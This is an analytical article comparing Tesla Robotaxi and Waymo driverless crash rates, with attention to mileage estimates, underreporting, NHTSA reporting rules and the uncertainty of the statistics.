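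Waymo's hub lists 21.1 million driverless miles in Austin through June 2026. Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* gives Waymo's average there as about 406,000 miles a week from April to June. Subtracting miles at that pace or a little below it leaves about 12 million miles by mid-January. At that mileage, Waymo had 4.3 crash reports per million miles, compared with 17.5 for Tesla over its estimated 800,000 miles.

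Tesla's reported rate was therefore about four times Waymo's. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 2.3 to 7.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Tesla's Austin cars had driven only 420,000 to 600,000 miles, the ratio would be 5.5 to 8.

Some of Waymo's reports don't belong in this comparison. They may include crashes with test drivers, whose miles Waymo doesn't count in its total, and minor crashes from before June 2025 that the current rule would exempt. Removing them would widen the gap. Electrek doesn't say what period its count covers, though. If the count began in June 2025, Waymo's earlier Austin miles should be removed too, which would narrow the gap, but those miles were probably a small part of the 12 million.

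By this formula, the comparison is fairly robust to missing reports. Even if Tesla had filed every crash, the two true rates would be equal only if Waymo had filed about a quarter of its own, and there is no sign that Waymo left out nearly that many.

The national figures are much closer. TechSpot's autumn article found 1,267 Waymo crashes in NHTSA's records over about 125 million driverless miles, or 10 per million. Tesla's driverless rate through September was 12 per million, with an interval of about 8 to 18, so this comparison does not distinguish the companies. But most of Waymo's reports date from before June 2025. Until then, the order required companies to report every ADS crash, so Waymo's reports include minor bumps that Tesla has never had to report.

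Outdated mileage totals can also distort the comparison. Electrek credited Waymo with over 25 million miles in January 2026 and over 127 million a month later. The insurance-pricing paper cites Waymo's own total of 170.7 million through December 2025. Dividing the same number of crashes by the lowest and highest of these totals gives rates that differ almost sevenfold. The paper avoids this by interpolating between Waymo's published totals to estimate the mileage for the exact period its crash data covers.

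### Differences that remain

Even with perfect reporting and matching dates, the two fleets would differ in ways that affect the number of crashes.

All of Tesla's first 17 crashes happened with a safety monitor aboard, an employee who could intervene, whereas Waymo's published rates cover only cars without one. Monitors presumably prevent some crashes, so Electrek argues that the software alone would have done worse. But Tesla's reported rate was 17.5 crashes per million miles with monitors and 12 without. Better software or easier routes could explain the difference, and so could missing reports, because monitors notice scrapes that an empty car may not. If Tesla reported driverless crashes about 70 percent as completely as crashes with monitors, the two true rates would be the same. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

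Motorhead found that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote employee driving the car. Tesla has five such reports. SAE's definitions distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person advises the system but the system still drives. If bad advice causes a Waymo to crash, Waymo must report it because the automated system was driving. But a crash during a long stretch of remote driving by a Tesla teleoperator may fall outside the General Order. Tesla could therefore report a smaller share of its crashes than Waymo even if both companies obey the rule.

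IIHS found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was about twice as large in Phoenix (76 percent fewer crashes) and Los Angeles (71 percent) as in San Francisco. A fleet's average therefore depends on where it drives, and Tesla's driverless cars were in Texas and Florida. Waymo also runs around the clock, while DoNews reports that by October Tesla had extended its hours to 6 a.m. to midnight, which still avoids most of the hours when drunk drivers are common.

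In six of Tesla's first 17 crashes, the Tesla was stopped. Because of the $1,000 reporting threshold, a company that estimates repair costs on the high side will report more crashes like these. Leaving them out of the comparison would remove this problem, but would also hide any tendency to stop in dangerous places.

Recent months are hard to compare because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, much later than Tesla does. Musk said the contest with Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest" after Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles there in one week of October. As Lambert pointed out, the mileage chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average, and across the country Waymo was driving about seven times as far. Crash rates calculated from that chart would have the same fault, and would also leave out many October crashes whose reports had not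 yet reached the public file.

### Comparisons that survive

A fair test would compare the companies in one city, over a quarter for which both companies' data are available. For Austin from July to September 2026, that means waiting for Waymo's mileage, due around the end of December, and for at least one or two more NHTSA releases to pick up late reports. The researcher would then keep only driverless crashes, apply the same criteria to both companies, and read the narratives to exclude trivial contacts. Finally, the researcher would repeat the calculation with different assumptions about the share of its crashes Tesla reported, such as 50, 75 and 100 percent, to see whether the answer changes.

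Severe outcomes are the most reliable to compare because they are harder to overlook than minor ones and less open to judgement, but they are rare. Waymo's most striking result, reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), is based on three crashes in 271 million miles. At that rate, Tesla's driverless fleet would be expected to have had none so far, so its lack of serious injuries doesn't show how it compares with Waymo.

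Air-bag deployments are somewhat more common. Waymo's cars have been in about 80 crashes in which an air bag deployed in any vehicle, or 0.3 per million miles. At that rate, the 3.1 million miles in Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report would produce about one such crash. Tesla reported none, but a fleet with Waymo's rate would have a 40 percent chance of having none over that distance, and a fleet with three times Waymo's rate would still have about a 6 percent chance. Tesla would need about 10 million driverless miles without a deployment to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below Waymo's. The 10 million "autonomous" miles it announced in December would be enough only if all of them were driverless.

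The DoNews summary of Tesla's report lists California among the places where the fleet drove the 3.1 million miles, but Tesla has no driverless service there. The total fits Tesla's driverless mileage in other states, so the summary probably mixes up where Tesla offers rides with where the fleet drove these miles. If the total did include Bay Area miles, the evidence would be weaker.

The result of the comparison with human drivers can hold even if some reports are missing. The table uses Tesla's estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, and shows what share of its own crashes Tesla must have counted for the result to hold at 95 percent confidence.

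| Outcome over 3.1 million driverless miles | Tesla | Human estimate | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bag deployment | 0 | 4 | More than 75% |
| Injury, as in Tesla's report | 0 | 9 | More than 33% |
| Injury, counting the alleged one in Dallas | 1 | 9 | More than 53% |

The 75 percent figure comes from supposing that Tesla's cars were as likely as human drivers to have a crash that sets off an air bag. They would then have had about four such crashes, and if Tesla counted three-quarters of them, the expected number in its report would be three. A fleet with an expected count of three still has a 5 percent chance of reporting none. If Tesla counted a smaller share, that chance would be higher, and a report of no air-bag crashes would no longer rule out a crash rate as high as the human average.

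Tesla probably reports more than 75 percent of air bag deployments in its own Robotaxis, because it operates the cars and their computers log the deployments. It may be less likely to learn of an air bag that deploys only in the other car.

Jang's comparison of crash types doesn't require mileage data. Because it is uncertain which crashes would have reached the police, the study gives results for both a strict and a loose standard. Missing reports don't distort the comparison if a company misses the same share of every type of crash, but they do if small scrapes are more likely to go missing than collisions with other cars, as seems likely for driverless Teslas. The comparison also ends in 2024, before the Robotaxi service began.

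### Why FSD (Supervised) and Waymo can't be ranked

Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, appears to have a third fewer severe crashes than Waymo if their published rates are compared directly. In February 2026, Tesla's safety page listed 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion FSD miles, or 0.19 per million miles. Waymo's rate of air bag crashes is 0.3 per million miles.

By the formula, that lead would disappear if Tesla's telemetry captured fewer than 64 percent of FSD's major collisions, and NHTSA has found that it misses some severe crashes. The ranking can also change with road type, even if no reports are missing. In Tesla's 2025 figures, FSD's rate on local streets is twice Waymo's overall rate, while its rate on highways, which Waymo's published comparison leaves out, is less than half Waymo's overall rate.

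The companies' definitions also differ. Waymo counts an air bag that deploys in any vehicle involved, while Tesla counts only its own car's restraints but includes seat-belt pre-tensioners. The first difference raises Waymo's count relative to Tesla's and the second raises Tesla's relative to Waymo's, but nobody outside the companies can measure either effect.

The federal file is no better for comparing Tesla with Waymo, because Tesla's redactions leave FSD crashes mixed with Autopilot ones and the crash-reporting criteria are much narrower for Level 2 systems than for automated driving systems (ADS).

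Above all, even a complete set of reports from both companies would compare a person working with software against software alone.

### Opposing readings of the Robotaxi record

Tesla's view is that its driverless cars have barely had a real crash. In July, its head of AI said that the reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Compton. That is true of many Robotaxi crashes but not all. Tesla's reports for May describe a car driving into a metal chain in Dallas and a teleoperator steering another into a tree stump in Houston. If neither car had a monitor aboard, at least two incidents don't fit the claim, which covers only driverless cars.

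Critics use the same record to argue that Robotaxis are far worse than people, but they have a much stronger case when they compare Tesla with Waymo. Waymo's reports come from the same federal system, and its Austin crash rate was about a quarter of Tesla's. The estimate Fortune repeated, that Robotaxis crash four times as often as people, is weak evidence because most of the 14 crashes were too minor to count in its human benchmark.

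EVXL saw no sign of learning, called the crash rate "a plateau at a bad rate", and predicted that it would stay between three and five times the human benchmark through mid-2026. Using EVXL's 229,000-mile figure, the driverless fleet's rate was about four and a half times the benchmark through July, so the prediction held. By September it was about 1.3 times. If the lower rate lasts after late reports arrive, the plateau has ended. EVXL also expected Tesla to keep redacting every crash narrative, but Tesla stopped in May.

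Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one. The IIHS study published five months later largely answered that question for Waymo, at least in the cities it covered. For Tesla, the question is still open. Its driverless fleet probably injures people less often than average human drivers do, if Tesla's benchmark is sound and the company reports most injuries. During its first seven months, the fleet had more reported crashes per mile in Austin than Waymo's did, and missing Tesla reports would make that gap larger. Figures covering the same months for both companies are needed to tell whether Tesla's driverless cars have since caught up.
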